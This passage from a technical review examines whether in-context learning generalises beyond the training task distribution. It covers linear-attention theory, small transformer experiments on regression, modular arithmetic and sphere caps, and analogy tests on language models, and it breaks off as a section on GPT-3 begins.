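A proper test of the support argument needs training tasks that leave out part of the task space. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test for linear attention. Each training task has a vector w drawn from one of two orthogonal r-dimensional subspaces. With r = 1 and d = 3, for example, the subspaces could be two lines, with half the training tasks of the form (a, 0, 0) and the other half (0, b, 0). A task such as (0.8, 0.6, 0) lies between the lines and has zero density in training.

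They proved that the trained layer still handles such tasks. For subspaces at any angle between the two training subspaces, the excess error falls below any chosen threshold once the prompts are long enough. For r = 5, no noise and a threshold of 0.1, their condition requires training and test prompts of 540 examples. For comparison, always answering zero gives an error of 5. The same result holds for more than two subspaces and any combination of them.

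The reason is that the layer cannot represent the gap between the subspaces. Its prediction is linear in w, so its squared error is quadratic in w, and the average training loss depends only on the averages of the products wᵢwⱼ. Two separate lines and a filled-in plane can have exactly the same averages. Minimising the loss for inputs with independent coordinates of variance one gives a layer that multiplies each component of w by

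v / [(1 + 1/n)v + (T + σ²)/n]

where v is the variance of the training tasks in that direction, T is their total variance over all directions and n is the length of the training prompts. If v is positive, the factor tends to 1 as n grows, and the layer recovers that component of w. If v is zero, the factor is zero, and the layer ignores that component in every prompt.

So the layer fails on directions that were missing altogether. Kwon and colleagues also considered training on a single r-dimensional subspace and testing on one rotated away from it by an angle θ. With unlimited examples the error tends to

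r sin²θ + σ²

For r = 5, the excess error is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where it equals the error of always answering zero. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a network trained on several subspaces. The network succeeds on any task in their span (all weighted sums of training tasks), and its error outside the span grows with the angle in the same way. The paper also shows that training converges faster if the subspaces share some directions, because the network learns the shared directions first.

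Applying three learners to the example with two lines shows how much depends on the learner. The entries are excess squared errors after unlimited noisy examples:

| Learner | New combination: w* = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | New direction: w* = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | 0.36 | 1 |
| One layer of linear attention | 0 | 1 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 |

The training distribution excludes both test tasks, but linear attention solves one of them and treats the other as if w were zero. This resembles the results on Lake and Baroni's grammars, where the network handled a held-out combination of familiar functions but could not reliably learn a held-out operation. The success on (0.8, 0.6, 0) is OOD generalisation by the definition based on support, although the layer learned nothing from training that distinguishes this task from the training tasks. Kwon and colleagues similarly suggest that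 ICL appears to generalise out of distribution because the test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks.

Generalisation in a given direction depends in practice on how much the training tasks varied in it, relative to the length of the prompts, and very little on whether that variance was exactly zero, so support is not quite the right boundary either. To keep the mathematics well behaved, both papers add a small variance ε in every direction and let it shrink to zero before the prompts become long. As long as ε is positive, every task is technically inside the support. But in the 2025 paper's numerical experiments ε is 0.00001, with r = 5 and prompts of 200 examples, so the factor above is about 0.0004 in the directions outside the training subspace. Recovering even half of a component in those directions would take training prompts of about 500,000 examples.

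For more flexible networks, it is also not enough that a new task lies in the span of the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on tasks from regions of a sphere. Even a narrow region spans the whole space of tasks, yet the transformers trained on the narrower regions failed outside them. These regions are all on one side of the sphere, so the theorems do not cover them. Still, a deeper network can evidently learn restrictions on the training tasks that a single linear layer cannot express.

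Kwon and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a small, six-layer GPT-2 model. In one experiment, where the tasks were curves, a model trained only on multiples of cos(πx) failed on mixtures of cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). When the training prompts included multiples of each of the three curves, but never a mixture, the model's error on mixtures was negligible.

### Measuring how well training and test tasks match

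Most real cases lie between these extremes, with some directions common in training and others rare. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an error formula for such cases. It again uses a simplified linear attention layer, with training tasks drawn from a normal distribution with covariance C_train and test tasks from one with covariance C_test. The layer trains on finite numbers of prompts and distinct tasks, and the formula holds in the limit where these numbers, the prompt length and the dimension d all grow large in fixed proportions.

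The error is a sum of two terms. One depends on C_test only through its total variance. The other measures misalignment:

e_misalign = (1/d) · trace(C_test K)

The matrix K has the same principal directions as C_train but in the opposite order, so a test task adds little to the error if its direction was common in training and a lot if its direction was rare.

A cruder measure, which is easy to compute by hand, replaces K with the inverse of C_train. Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in a second. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. It drops to 0.67 if the test tasks have all their variance in the first direction, and rises to 2 if they have it all in the second. K also accounts for noise, short prompts and the limited number of training tasks.

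Letey and colleagues then tested the measure on a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention. The rank correlation between misalignment and error was 0.99 across many test distributions. The crude measure reached 0.96, so a basic comparison of variances direction by direction predicted error nearly as well in this experiment.

The formula also shows that more diverse training can hurt, where diversity means the number of distinct tasks drawn from the same training distribution. More diversity reduced the error when the test tasks matched that distribution, but could increase it, sometimes over the whole range of diversity, when they lay in directions that were weak in training. Presumably this is because the layer learns more accurately which directions are common, and relying on that increases the error on test tasks in the rare ones. Kwon and colleagues' results don't contradict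 this, because the diversity they study adds directions that were missing before.

A difference between the training and test distributions can also make the test easier. For a fixed training distribution and a fixed total variance, the lowest error occurs when all test tasks lie in the strongest training direction. Such a test set is formally out of distribution, but it is easier than one drawn from the training distribution. Training on the test distribution is not always best either. When training included few distinct tasks, test error was sometimes lower if the training tasks were concentrated more heavily on the strongest directions than the test tasks were, although too much concentration raised it. A report that a model did well under "a shift in the task distribution" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction of the shift.

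### Why low test loss does not settle the matter

All these results concern learners whose behaviour follows from their equations. For a large language model, developers mostly know the average loss on held-out text. Reizinger and colleagues argue that even a very low loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, because OOD behaviour is non-identifiable, meaning that models with the same loss can behave differently outside the training distribution.

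Their simplest example is a language in which every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules define it: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training. A model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's, or it could add anything else. Test loss is an average over strings from the language, and none of them start with "abaa", so the model's continuation doesn't affect the loss.

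Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it prompts of eight letters that broke the second rule. It balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. They also trained two other versions with an additional loss term, one on helpful examples and one on deliberately misleading ones. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the letters. This shows that models with the same test loss can behave differently on such prompts, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such different models, because two of the versions were trained on additional examples. Since the test loss doesn't explain the 43.7% rate, Reizinger and colleagues look for an explanation in inductive biases, the preferences for some solutions over others that come from the architecture and the training method.

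Although a real corpus may give every prompt some tiny probability, a model can still answer rare prompts wrongly with almost no increase in its average loss. Suppose that one string in a billion ends in a certain kind of few-shot prompt, and that a good model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. If we swap these two probabilities, the model always prefers the wrong answer to such prompts. The average loss per string rises by 0.3 × ln 2 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.0000000002, which no practical test could detect. Reizinger and colleagues use a similar swap in the theoretical model of Xie and colleagues. They prove that for any difference in loss, however small, there is a second model within that difference of the first that gives the wrong answer to sufficiently long few-shot prompts. They construct this second model by hand, so the proof does not imply that training would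 find it.

An ideal Bayesian fails on excluded tasks, but a network can have nearly ideal loss without failing on them. Long prompts from an excluded task are extremely rare under the training distribution, so the network's performance on them barely affects its loss. It may do better on them than the ideal Bayesian, as Goddard and colleagues' transformers did, or worse.

### From linear functions to language

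The linear models show that a learner can solve tasks that had zero probability in its training distribution, so they refute the general claim that in-context learning can never reach outside the training tasks. They also show that which new tasks a learner can solve depends on the learner as well as on the data, since the three learners in the table had the same training tasks and prompts.

Predicting how a commercial language model will behave from these results is much harder. Kwon and colleagues call the failure outside the span a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, but their evidence consists of theorems about one linear layer and experiments with small networks trained on simple linear and non-linear numerical functions. In the earlier paper, they attribute the OOD abilities of large language models to the diversity of the models' training data. That is a reasonable conjecture,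 but neither paper tests it on language.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to write language tasks as lists of weights. In the linear model, "new combination" and "new direction" have exact meanings, and computing a projection shows which one applies. The theory predicts success with a new combination and failure with a new direction, but the laboratory's notation has no agreed set of directions to project onto, so we cannot tell which prediction applies.

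## Experiments with models trained from scratch on known tasks

For a small network trained from scratch, anyone can check whether a task lies outside the training distribution, because the experimenter wrote the program that generated every training prompt. The experimenter can also train an identical network on the test tasks. If that network solves them, the original one did not fail because the tasks were too hard for its architecture. Most of the networks below are small versions of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They have several layers and ordinary softmax attention, so the algebra that solves a single linear layer no longer applies, and researchers have to measure how the networks behave.

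### New tasks from the old source

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on noiseless linear functions with 20 weights. They divided the squared error by 20, so always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. On functions not seen in training, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares is exact with 20 or more examples.

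Memorised functions cannot explain this result. If the network had stored a billion random weight lists and used the one nearest to the truth, its error in 20 dimensions would typically be about 0.15, roughly 250 times the measured error. Garg and colleagues conclude that the network's weights encode a procedure for learning linear functions. But the test functions came from the same normal distribution as the training functions, so they were unseen but not out of distribution.

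*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of distinct tasks used to train a transformer. With few tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contains only those tasks, and it could not solve any others. Above a threshold number of tasks, it behaved like ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression is the ideal method when the task can be any draw from a normal distribution. Raventós and colleagues call the unseen tasks "fundamentally new".

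The test tasks are out of distribution by the definition based on support, because a finite list of training tasks gives zero probability to every task not on it. However, Goddard and colleagues point out that the training tasks were sampled from the same distribution as the test tasks, so the network had to fill in the gaps between sampled points, as in ordinary generalisation. The result shows that a network can stop relying on its list of training tasks, but it doesn't show what happens when the test tasks come from a different distribution.

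### Mixtures of familiar functions

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained networks with 9.5 million parameters on mixtures of function classes. One mixture combined dense linear functions, where all 20 coefficients are non-zero, with sparse ones, where only two are. The resulting network did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone, so it could identify the class from the in-context examples.

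It could not do the same with a class missing from training. A network trained only on sparse linear functions did badly on dense linear ones, and vice versa. Another network was trained on straight lines and sinusoids (wave-shaped curves) in one dimension. It predicted well when the examples came from either kind of function, but erratically when they came from a weighted sum of a line and a sinusoid. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated the sum, presumably because the sum was then close to a plain line or a plain sinusoid.

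Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves with unusual frequencies. The training frequencies came from a gamma distribution with an average of 1. Every positive frequency was possible, but one above 5 turns up only about twice in a hundred million draws. The network did well on common frequencies and much worse as the frequencies became rarer. All of these waves are inside the support, so the failure is another sign that support is the wrong boundary for what counts as out-of-distribution. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that the abilities of such models may depend more on what the training mixture covers than on any built-in tendency to generalise.

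### What a network does with an unfamiliar function class

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, looked at what a network predicts when it fails in this way. They trained three separate GPT-2 models on prompts with 20-dimensional inputs, each on one class of functions:

- linear: y = w·x
- quadratic: y = w·x², where x² means squaring each input number separately
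- small network: y = w₁·ReLU(W₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero

They then tested every model on all three classes. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary model of the *training* class to the examples in the test prompt by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. For instance, they compared a GPT-2 trained on linear examples and tested on quadratic ones with a linear model fitted to the same quadratic examples.

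Each GPT-2 reached an error near zero on its own class. On a new class, its error approached that of its counterpart as the number of examples grew. Like their counterparts, the linear and quadratic GPT-2 models had an error on a new class that peaked at exactly 20 examples. A rule with 20 weights has just enough freedom to fit 20 examples perfectly, but if the outputs come from a different kind of rule, a perfect fit can require extreme weights that predict badly on other inputs. With more examples, the fit becomes less extreme and the error drops again. This peak would be unexpected in a network that had learned the new class.

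How well linear rules approximate a new function class depends on the class. For the quadratic functions, the best linear rule predicts zero for every query, as in the earlier example of y = x². For cubic functions, y = w·x³, the best linear rule is 3w·x, and with standard normal inputs its mean squared error is 60% lower than that of always predicting zero. A network that can only produce linear rules would therefore appear to succeed partially on cubic functions, so a middling score on a new task can come entirely from approximating it with an old one.

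Wang and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 on all three classes at once and tested it on four new ones: square roots, cubics, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and small networks with a different non-linearity. On each, the mixed model did about as well as the best single-class model, which was always the one trained on small networks. Training on both linear and quadratic functions did not make the mixed model noticeably better at sums of the two.

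Training on more tasks of the same kind did not help either. Wang and colleagues put the threshold in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues at about 16,000 to 33,000 training tasks. They trained models on up to a million linear functions, and none got better at quadratic functions or small networks. They present this as a refutation, which overstates it, because Raventós and colleagues trained and tested their models on linear functions. That earlier result stands, but it does not extend to other function classes.

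### Unseen labels and retrieval

The most familiar evidence that language models learn new tasks from a prompt comes from tests with meaningless labels. A model sees film reviews labelled "foo" or "bar" instead of "positive" or "negative" and then classifies a new review correctly, even though its training text probably never used these labels for this purpose. Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds an example that resembles the query and copies its label. They built two artificial tasks to find out where this ability could come from.

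The simpler task tests retrieval alone. It uses a fixed, numbered table of vectors that stand in for words. Each input is one of the first five entries, and its label is the entry s places further down. For example, if s is 300, the label for entry 2 is entry 302. The shift s stays the same within a prompt but changes between prompts. With only five possible inputs, the query has almost certainly appeared with its label earlier in a prompt of 20 examples, so a network can succeed by copying that label without working out s.

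Three networks were each trained on a different range of shifts: 50 to 150, 50 to 250 or 50 to 450. All three did well on shifts of 50 to 150. On shifts of 10 to 20 and 500 to 600, which produce labels that none of them had trained on, the networks trained on wider ranges had lower error.

The other task adds a rule that the network has to infer. The label's position in the table is

floor(0.4 · w·x) + s

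where floor means rounding down. The linear part stands for judging whether a review is positive, and the shift s stands for the arbitrary choice of "foo" or "bar". Suppose 0.4 · w·x comes to 2.3 for the query and s is 3,000. The correct label is then entry 3,002. An earlier example with a value of 2.8 has the same label, so a network that has estimated w can find this example and copy from it. There are far fewer classes than examples, so a prompt of about 50 examples very probably includes one to copy.

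The training ranges for s were now 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 and 100 to 2,000. Only the network trained on the widest range did well on shifts of 3,000 to 3,100, which were outside all three ranges. Wang and colleagues then replaced the linear part with a quadratic one. The networks failed even though the correct label was in the prompt, and training on the widest range did not help. A network that has learned only linear rules compares examples by the wrong kind of similarity, so it cannot tell which label to copy.

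In the strict sense, success on the shifts around 3,000 is OOD generalisation, because those labels had zero probability in training. But only the names were new, and the network used the same rule for measuring resemblance and the same copying operation that it had learned in training, much as the network of Goddard and colleagues would handle a new w from inside its training region. These experiments are a reason for optimism about a model trained on varied relabellings if the laboratory's notation only puts new symbols on ordinary arithmetic, but not if it introduces new operations.

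The experiments show that retrieval is enough to succeed with meaningless labels and that a network can learn retrieval through varied training, but they do not show that large language models classify "foo" and "bar" reviews this way.

### A test on Llama

Wang and colleagues tried to extend the argument to Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta trained on ordinary text. They sorted 1,000 words from its vocabulary into ten classes by a random linear rule. The model represents each word as an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the rule used only the first 30. Ten arbitrary words served as labels. The model was given words with their labels and had to label another word.

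Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better in a retrieval version, where ten words and their labels appeared repeatedly in the same prompt and the model only had to repeat the label it had already seen for a word. The older Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 on a similar classification task. The GPT-2 learned to solve it, so they attribute Llama's failure to the novelty of the task.

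The control was much easier, though. It used embeddings of 20 numbers, while Llama would have had to learn that under 1% of the 4,096 numbers in its embeddings mattered. A few hundred examples do not determine a linear rule over thousands of numbers, so any learner would struggle without a hint about which ones to use. The classes also had no meaning that a reader of the words could detect. The result shows that Llama-3-8B did not learn an arbitrary numerical rule about its own embeddings, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can learn new tasks that a person could learn from the same examples.

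Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on recognisable tasks. The model had to give an antonym or a translation with the letters reversed, so the antonym answer for "hot" would be "dloc". It more often reversed the query itself and answered "toh". Wang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the more common of the two tasks. But reversing the query is also easier, because it takes one step instead of two, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

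### A theorem about choosing between old tasks

When several training tasks compete, Wang and colleagues find that the network tends to use the one that fits the examples best. They support this with a theorem about an ideal predictor. In their set-up the training tasks are linear and form clusters. Each cluster has a central weight list of length one, around which its tasks vary with variance σ_w², and a typical location for its inputs. The outputs have noise of variance σ_y². The ideal prediction is an average of linear rules, one per cluster. As the examples come in, the share of cluster α relative to cluster β changes by the factor

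exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w)

The term Ψ_μ favours the cluster whose inputs are more like those in the prompt. By the theorem, Ψ_w is zero or positive if α's central rule has a lower average squared error on the examples than β's. Wang and colleagues call this the low-test-error preference, where "test error" means the error on the examples in the test prompt. The examples may come from any function, linear or not, because the condition depends only on the two errors.

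If the inputs in the prompt are uncorrelated and have a mean square of exactly one, the algebra gives the size of the effect:

Ψ_w = T·Δ / (2(σ_y² + T·σ_w²))

Here T is the number of examples and Δ is β's error minus α's. When Δ = 0.5 and σ_w² = 0.1, Ψ_w approaches 2.5 as the prompt gets longer, which multiplies the odds in favour of α by about 12. The effect levels off because the examples also pull each cluster's rule towards the data, so the cluster's original centre matters less as examples are added.

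The theorem covers less than the experiments do. Wang and colleagues call its conditions mild, but one requires exactly these standardised inputs, and another, as printed, cannot hold for inputs with more than one coordinate. It requires the matrix xxᵀ of a single input to have no eigenvalue below 1, but with several coordinates this matrix always has an eigenvalue of zero. More importantly, the ideal predictor in this set-up gives linear answers whatever the prompt contains. The theorem assumes that the predictor has only its old rules, and describes how it selects among them.

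### Generalising from part of a sphere to the whole

Goddard and colleagues obtained the opposite result. Each of their linear tasks has ten weights and is a point on the unit sphere. The training tasks come from a cap, which contains all points within an angle φ of a fixed direction. At 90° the cap is half the sphere, and at 180° it is the whole sphere. They trained twelve ten-layer transformers, one for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They then tested each one on narrow bands of tasks at every distance from the centre of the cap, using prompts with 50 examples.

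For caps narrower than about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it, although those trained on caps of 45° or more had some success on the far side. For caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere on the sphere, including regions with no training tasks. When the outputs had noise with a variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

The change came at about 120° in three dimensions as well as in ten. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap may leave too little out to count, since it covers about 94% of the sphere because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. In three dimensions, it covers only 75%. Networks with two, three and ten layers all changed at the same angle.

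These networks beat the ideal Bayesian outside the cap, because a Bayesian can never give weight to a task that its prior excludes. With noisy outputs, a cap of 150° and a task 175° from the centre, the ideal Bayesian is still 25° from the true task after unlimited examples, with an excess error of 0.19. The transformers trained on wide caps behaved much like least squares, which excludes no task. Goddard and colleagues leave open what kind of prior would reproduce this behaviour. A plausible explanation is that a network gains little from learning where a wide cap ends. After a few dozen examples the data nearly determine the task, so ruling out a small region hardly improves the predictions. The gain is large with a narrow cap, especially on short prompts, which count towards the training loss along with every other length up to 50.

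Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of distinct training tasks along with the width of the cap. They used ten numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the same twelve widths, and trained each combination four times, which makes 480 models. For each model they measured the error near the centre of the cap and at 175° from it, scaled both, and counted a scaled error below 0.01 as success. At 175° this corresponds to an unscaled error of 0.04. Three regimes appeared:

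| Regime | Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-weights learning | Few | Fails | Fails |
| Generalisation within the task distribution | Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Generalisation beyond the task distribution | Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the in-weights learning regime, the network fits the tasks it trained on and little else. The number of tasks needed to leave this regime depends on the cap's width. A few tasks scattered over a wide cap are further apart than the same number in a narrow one, and networks trained on a few tasks in a wide cap did poorly even near its centre. A test like the one Raventós and colleagues used cannot distinguish the middle regime from the last, because its test tasks come from the same region as the training tasks.

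The angle varies with the set-up. It was about 135° for a classification task. For small non-linear networks with 12 weights, it was about 60° when all the weights came from one sphere and about 135° when each layer's weights came from their own sphere. When Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs to a cap and let the tasks vary freely, the change came at about 105° and was less clean. They also tested weight lists shorter than any in training, which networks trained on caps of 45° or more handled with no drop in performance.

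### Region or function class

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different shifts. Goddard and colleagues test a new region of the same function class, while Wang and colleagues test a new class. For linear tasks, least squares finds the right weights anywhere on the sphere, so a network that comes close to this procedure on most of the sphere needs to learn nothing more for the rest. Learning that procedure, however well, is not enough for y = w·x², because the network would first have to square the inputs. The quadratic test requires an operation that was missing from training, as "four times" was in Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiment, while the spherical test withholds only some of the values to which a known operation applies.

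With up to 20 noiseless examples, some linear rule fits whatever the outputs are, so the answer the network learned to give in linear training differs from the correct answer on the quadratic test. With more than 20 examples, no linear rule fits. A flexible learner could take this as evidence that the rule is of a new kind, but the GPT-2 trained on linear functions still behaved like a linear fit.

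The boundary between function classes, however, depends on how the functions are described. If the 20 inputs and their squares are put into one list of 40 numbers, linear and quadratic functions are both linear in that list. The linear ones have zeros in the last 20 weights, and the quadratic ones have zeros in the first 20. Changing class therefore means moving in a direction at right angles to every training task, and Kwon and colleagues proved that a layer of linear attention learns nothing there. Goddard and colleagues cite an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to the training tasks, even though the class had not changed. Tasks drawn from a cap of any width, by contrast, span the whole space.

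Kwon and colleagues (2026) reconcile the two papers by arguing that transformers generalise to tasks in the span of the training tasks, but not beyond it. All the experiments here are consistent with failure beyond the span, but the failures after training on narrow caps show that transformers don't always succeed within it. Sparse linear functions also span the space, since two non-zero weights can be in any position, yet the sparse-trained network of Yadlowsky and colleagues failed on dense functions. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports another failure within the linear class. A 12-layer transformer trained on problems with five unknowns did much worse than gradient descent when the outputs had a different distribution than in training. A different architecture, applied repeatedly, had an error 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's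 on such outputs, so the data alone did not cause the failure.

Sums of familiar functions, which lie in the span by definition, are the least settled case. Kwon and colleagues' small GPT-2 handled mixtures of three cosine curves after training on each curve separately. But the networks of Yadlowsky and colleagues failed on a line plus a wave, and Wang and colleagues' mixed model showed no noticeable gain on linear plus quadratic functions. Several differences could explain this. With three fixed curves, a network has to find only three coefficients, while a linear plus quadratic function has 40. The waves of Yadlowsky and colleagues varied in frequency, so no short list of curves spans them. None of these papers tests which difference matters.

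### Modular arithmetic, and abilities that fade

Most of these tasks have continuous weights. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, studied a finite set with clear boundaries. Each task is a rule

z = ax + by mod 29

where "mod 29" means keeping the remainder after division by 29. With a = 2 and b = 3, the inputs 5 and 10 give 40, and the remainder is 11. There are 29² = 841 tasks. He and colleagues trained on some of them and held out the rest, and they also held out some of the input pairs. The network saw up to 32 examples and never saw a or b.

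Holding out both tasks and inputs gives four possible outcomes in a six-layer network. The network may solve the trained tasks only on inputs seen in training, or on new inputs too. It may solve new tasks only on inputs seen in training, or on new inputs too. It could solve new tasks once training included about 256 tasks, or 30% of the total, but its performance on the trained tasks got worse at the same time. He and colleagues read this as a change of method, from recognising which memorised rule produced the examples to computing the rule from them.

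This result gives limited support to the distinction between region and class. Every held-out task uses the same formula as the training tasks, and with 256 training tasks, almost every value of a and of b will have appeared in training in some other combination. He et al. describe the network as combining tasks it has already solved. They did not test a different rule, such as z = axy mod 29, so their "out-of-distribution" refers to new coefficients in a known formula.

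With 256 training tasks, the six-layer network's accuracy on new tasks rose during training and later fell, so He and colleagues had to stop training early to preserve its ability to generalise. A four-layer network still generalised to new tasks at the end of training, but a two-layer network failed on them. He and colleagues suggest that a memorising mechanism and a general one compete inside the network, and that the memorising one eventually dominates if the network has enough capacity to memorise all the tasks. With 512 tasks, the general mechanism dominated.

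Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, work out when this should happen in a simple model of text. Each document has one topic, which is a list of probabilities for K words, and consists of T words drawn independently from that list. The training documents share D topics. A predictor can store these topics and infer which one the document has. Or it can ignore them and estimate the probabilities from the document itself. The best estimate for an unknown topic after t words is

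probability of a word = (times it has occurred + 1) / (t + K)

With K = 32, a word that has occurred 9 times in 128 words gets a probability of 10/160, or about 6%. The amount of training data a network needs to learn this simple rule does not depend on D. To store the topics, a network has to estimate about D·K probabilities, which takes more than D·K training words. For 512 topics and 32 words, D·K is 16,384, which is only 128 documents of 128 words each. Beyond that point, the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to D(K − 1)/(2NT), where N is the number of documents.

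With many topics, the network therefore goes through a period in which it has learned only the general rule. More documents then make it better on the training topics and worse on new ones. Trained transformers followed these predictions closely. In a test with 64 words and only 32 topics, the network did worse on new topics than if it had given all 64 words the same probability. With 8,192 topics, it used the general rule for old and new topics alike. The new topics came from the same source as the training topics, so this is the kind of novelty that Raventós and colleagues studied. The training distribution alone does not determine whether a network generalises to new tasks, since two networks trained on the same topics can differ because one saw more documents.

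### How far small models can take the argument

Each of these networks trained on at most a few kinds of function, laid out in one format, and answered each query with a single prediction. A commercial language model has trained on text that may include regression tables, cipher puzzles and program code, and it can write out intermediate steps before it answers. A small network's failure on quadratic functions after linear training shows that in-context learning does not automatically extend to new function classes, but it does not show that quadratic functions, or any other particular task, are new to a large model. The small networks' successes are just as hard to apply to large models because, as Goddard and colleagues concede, it is unclear how to measure the similarity of two tasks outside linear problems.

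Wang and colleagues discuss findings that seem to contradict their claim that success depends on familiar tasks. Other researchers report that language models can learn various linear and non-linear functions from examples, and can identify who wrote private messages that were not in the training text. Wang and colleagues reply that the models may have trained on similar tasks, such as other authorship problems or statistical data. That may be true, but when a large model's corpus is unknown, any success can be explained this way unless someone looks for similar tasks in the training data. In a small network, the claim can be refuted because the list of training tasks is complete.

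## Analogy experiments: transfer to unfamiliar material

Even without a list of a commercial model's training tasks, researchers can test whether the model can apply a rule it handles well to material that probably never appeared with that rule in the training text. Psychologists have long studied this kind of transfer in people as analogy, and several groups have now tested language models for it.

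### Relations and surface

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory, in which an analogy carries relations from one set of items, the source, to another, the target. The standard example compares an atom with the solar system. Electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun, so the mapping pairs the nucleus with the sun and electrons with planets. It ignores the objects' own properties, such as the sun's heat and colour. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, credit the theory with explaining why people prefer to map whole systems of relations rather than isolated features. They also report the criticism that the theory starts from relations already written down, whereas a person with a new problem first has to find out which relations matter.

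Surface similarity is a resemblance between items, and relational similarity is a resemblance between the ways items are connected. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to ?". Young children often answer "egg", which goes with chickens, while the relation "lives in" gives "chicken coop". In near transfer, the new material shares both the relation and a surface resemblance with the original, as when someone compares a pyramid with an iceberg. In far transfer, it shares only the relation, as when someone compares consciousness with an iceberg because most of each is hidden.

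This distinction gives a test for individual cases, which is to check whether copying the answer from the prompt example most similar to the query would be correct. If it would, the model's success shows only that it can detect similarity, which was all the small networks needed to find a matching example and copy its label. If copying would give a wrong answer and applying the relation would give the right one, success is evidence of transfer, though not proof, because the model may know the answer from training.

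### One problem in three alphabets

Most of the experiments use letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s. Here is one problem in three versions:

```
Normal alphabet:    a b c → a b d     i j k → ?
Permuted alphabet:  x y l → x y k     w b f → ?
Symbols:            * @ % → * @ !     ^ # ~ → ?
```

In the normal alphabet, the source changes a b c to a b d, and d is the letter after c. The mapping pairs a b c with i j k, so k has the role of c, and carrying over the relation "next letter" gives i j l. Copying the example's answer would give a b d. A more literal rule, "replace the last letter with d", also fits the example and would give i j d, but most people prefer i j l. The letters, their order and the relation are all familiar to a language model, and so is the puzzle, since web pages discuss such problems. The model can get the fact that l follows k from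 its weights.

For the permuted version, the prompt gives a "fictional alphabet" that begins x y l k w b f z. In this order k follows l and z follows f, so the answer is w b z. The letters, the layout and the idea of the next item in a list are still familiar, but the order is new and the model can get it only from the prompt. Knowledge of the normal alphabet is misleading because k comes just before l there, so a model that relied on it would treat the change from l to k as a step backwards and answer w b e.

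The symbol version comes with a list that begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $`, so the answer is `^ # $`. Each character is on an ordinary keyboard, and "next in the list" is the same relation as before. The order of the characters and their use as an alphabet are new.

In all three versions, the example and the query use the same kind of material, so the far transfer is from the training text to the prompt. Far transfer can also occur within the prompt, from the example to the query. In "a b c → a b d; cold cool warm → ?", the example uses letters, the query uses temperature words, and the expected answer is "cold cool hot".

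Even far transfer need not be a task-level shift. The model has to replace the last item with the one that follows it in a given list, and a large corpus contains many ordered lists, such as days, months, musical notes and chapter numbers. It may also contain programming exercises that sort words by an invented alphabet. Changing letters to symbols changes the material but not the rule, much as Lake and Baroni's held-out grammar used new names for trained operations. Success with symbols is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn a new rule. Failure can be more informative. If nothing else about the test caused it, it suggests that the model can apply the rule only to familiar material. The dispute over the GPT models is largely about whether something else about the test caused their failures.

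### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; journal version 2023), which compared text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, with 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The problems used six types of change to a string: extending it, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter out of sequence and sorting. Some problems also required a generalisation, such as from single letters to pairs (i i j j k k l l) or to a string in reverse order. Webb and colleagues call the test zero-shot because GPT-3 had no training on the task, but each prompt contains one worked pair, so this report treats it as in-context learning from one example.

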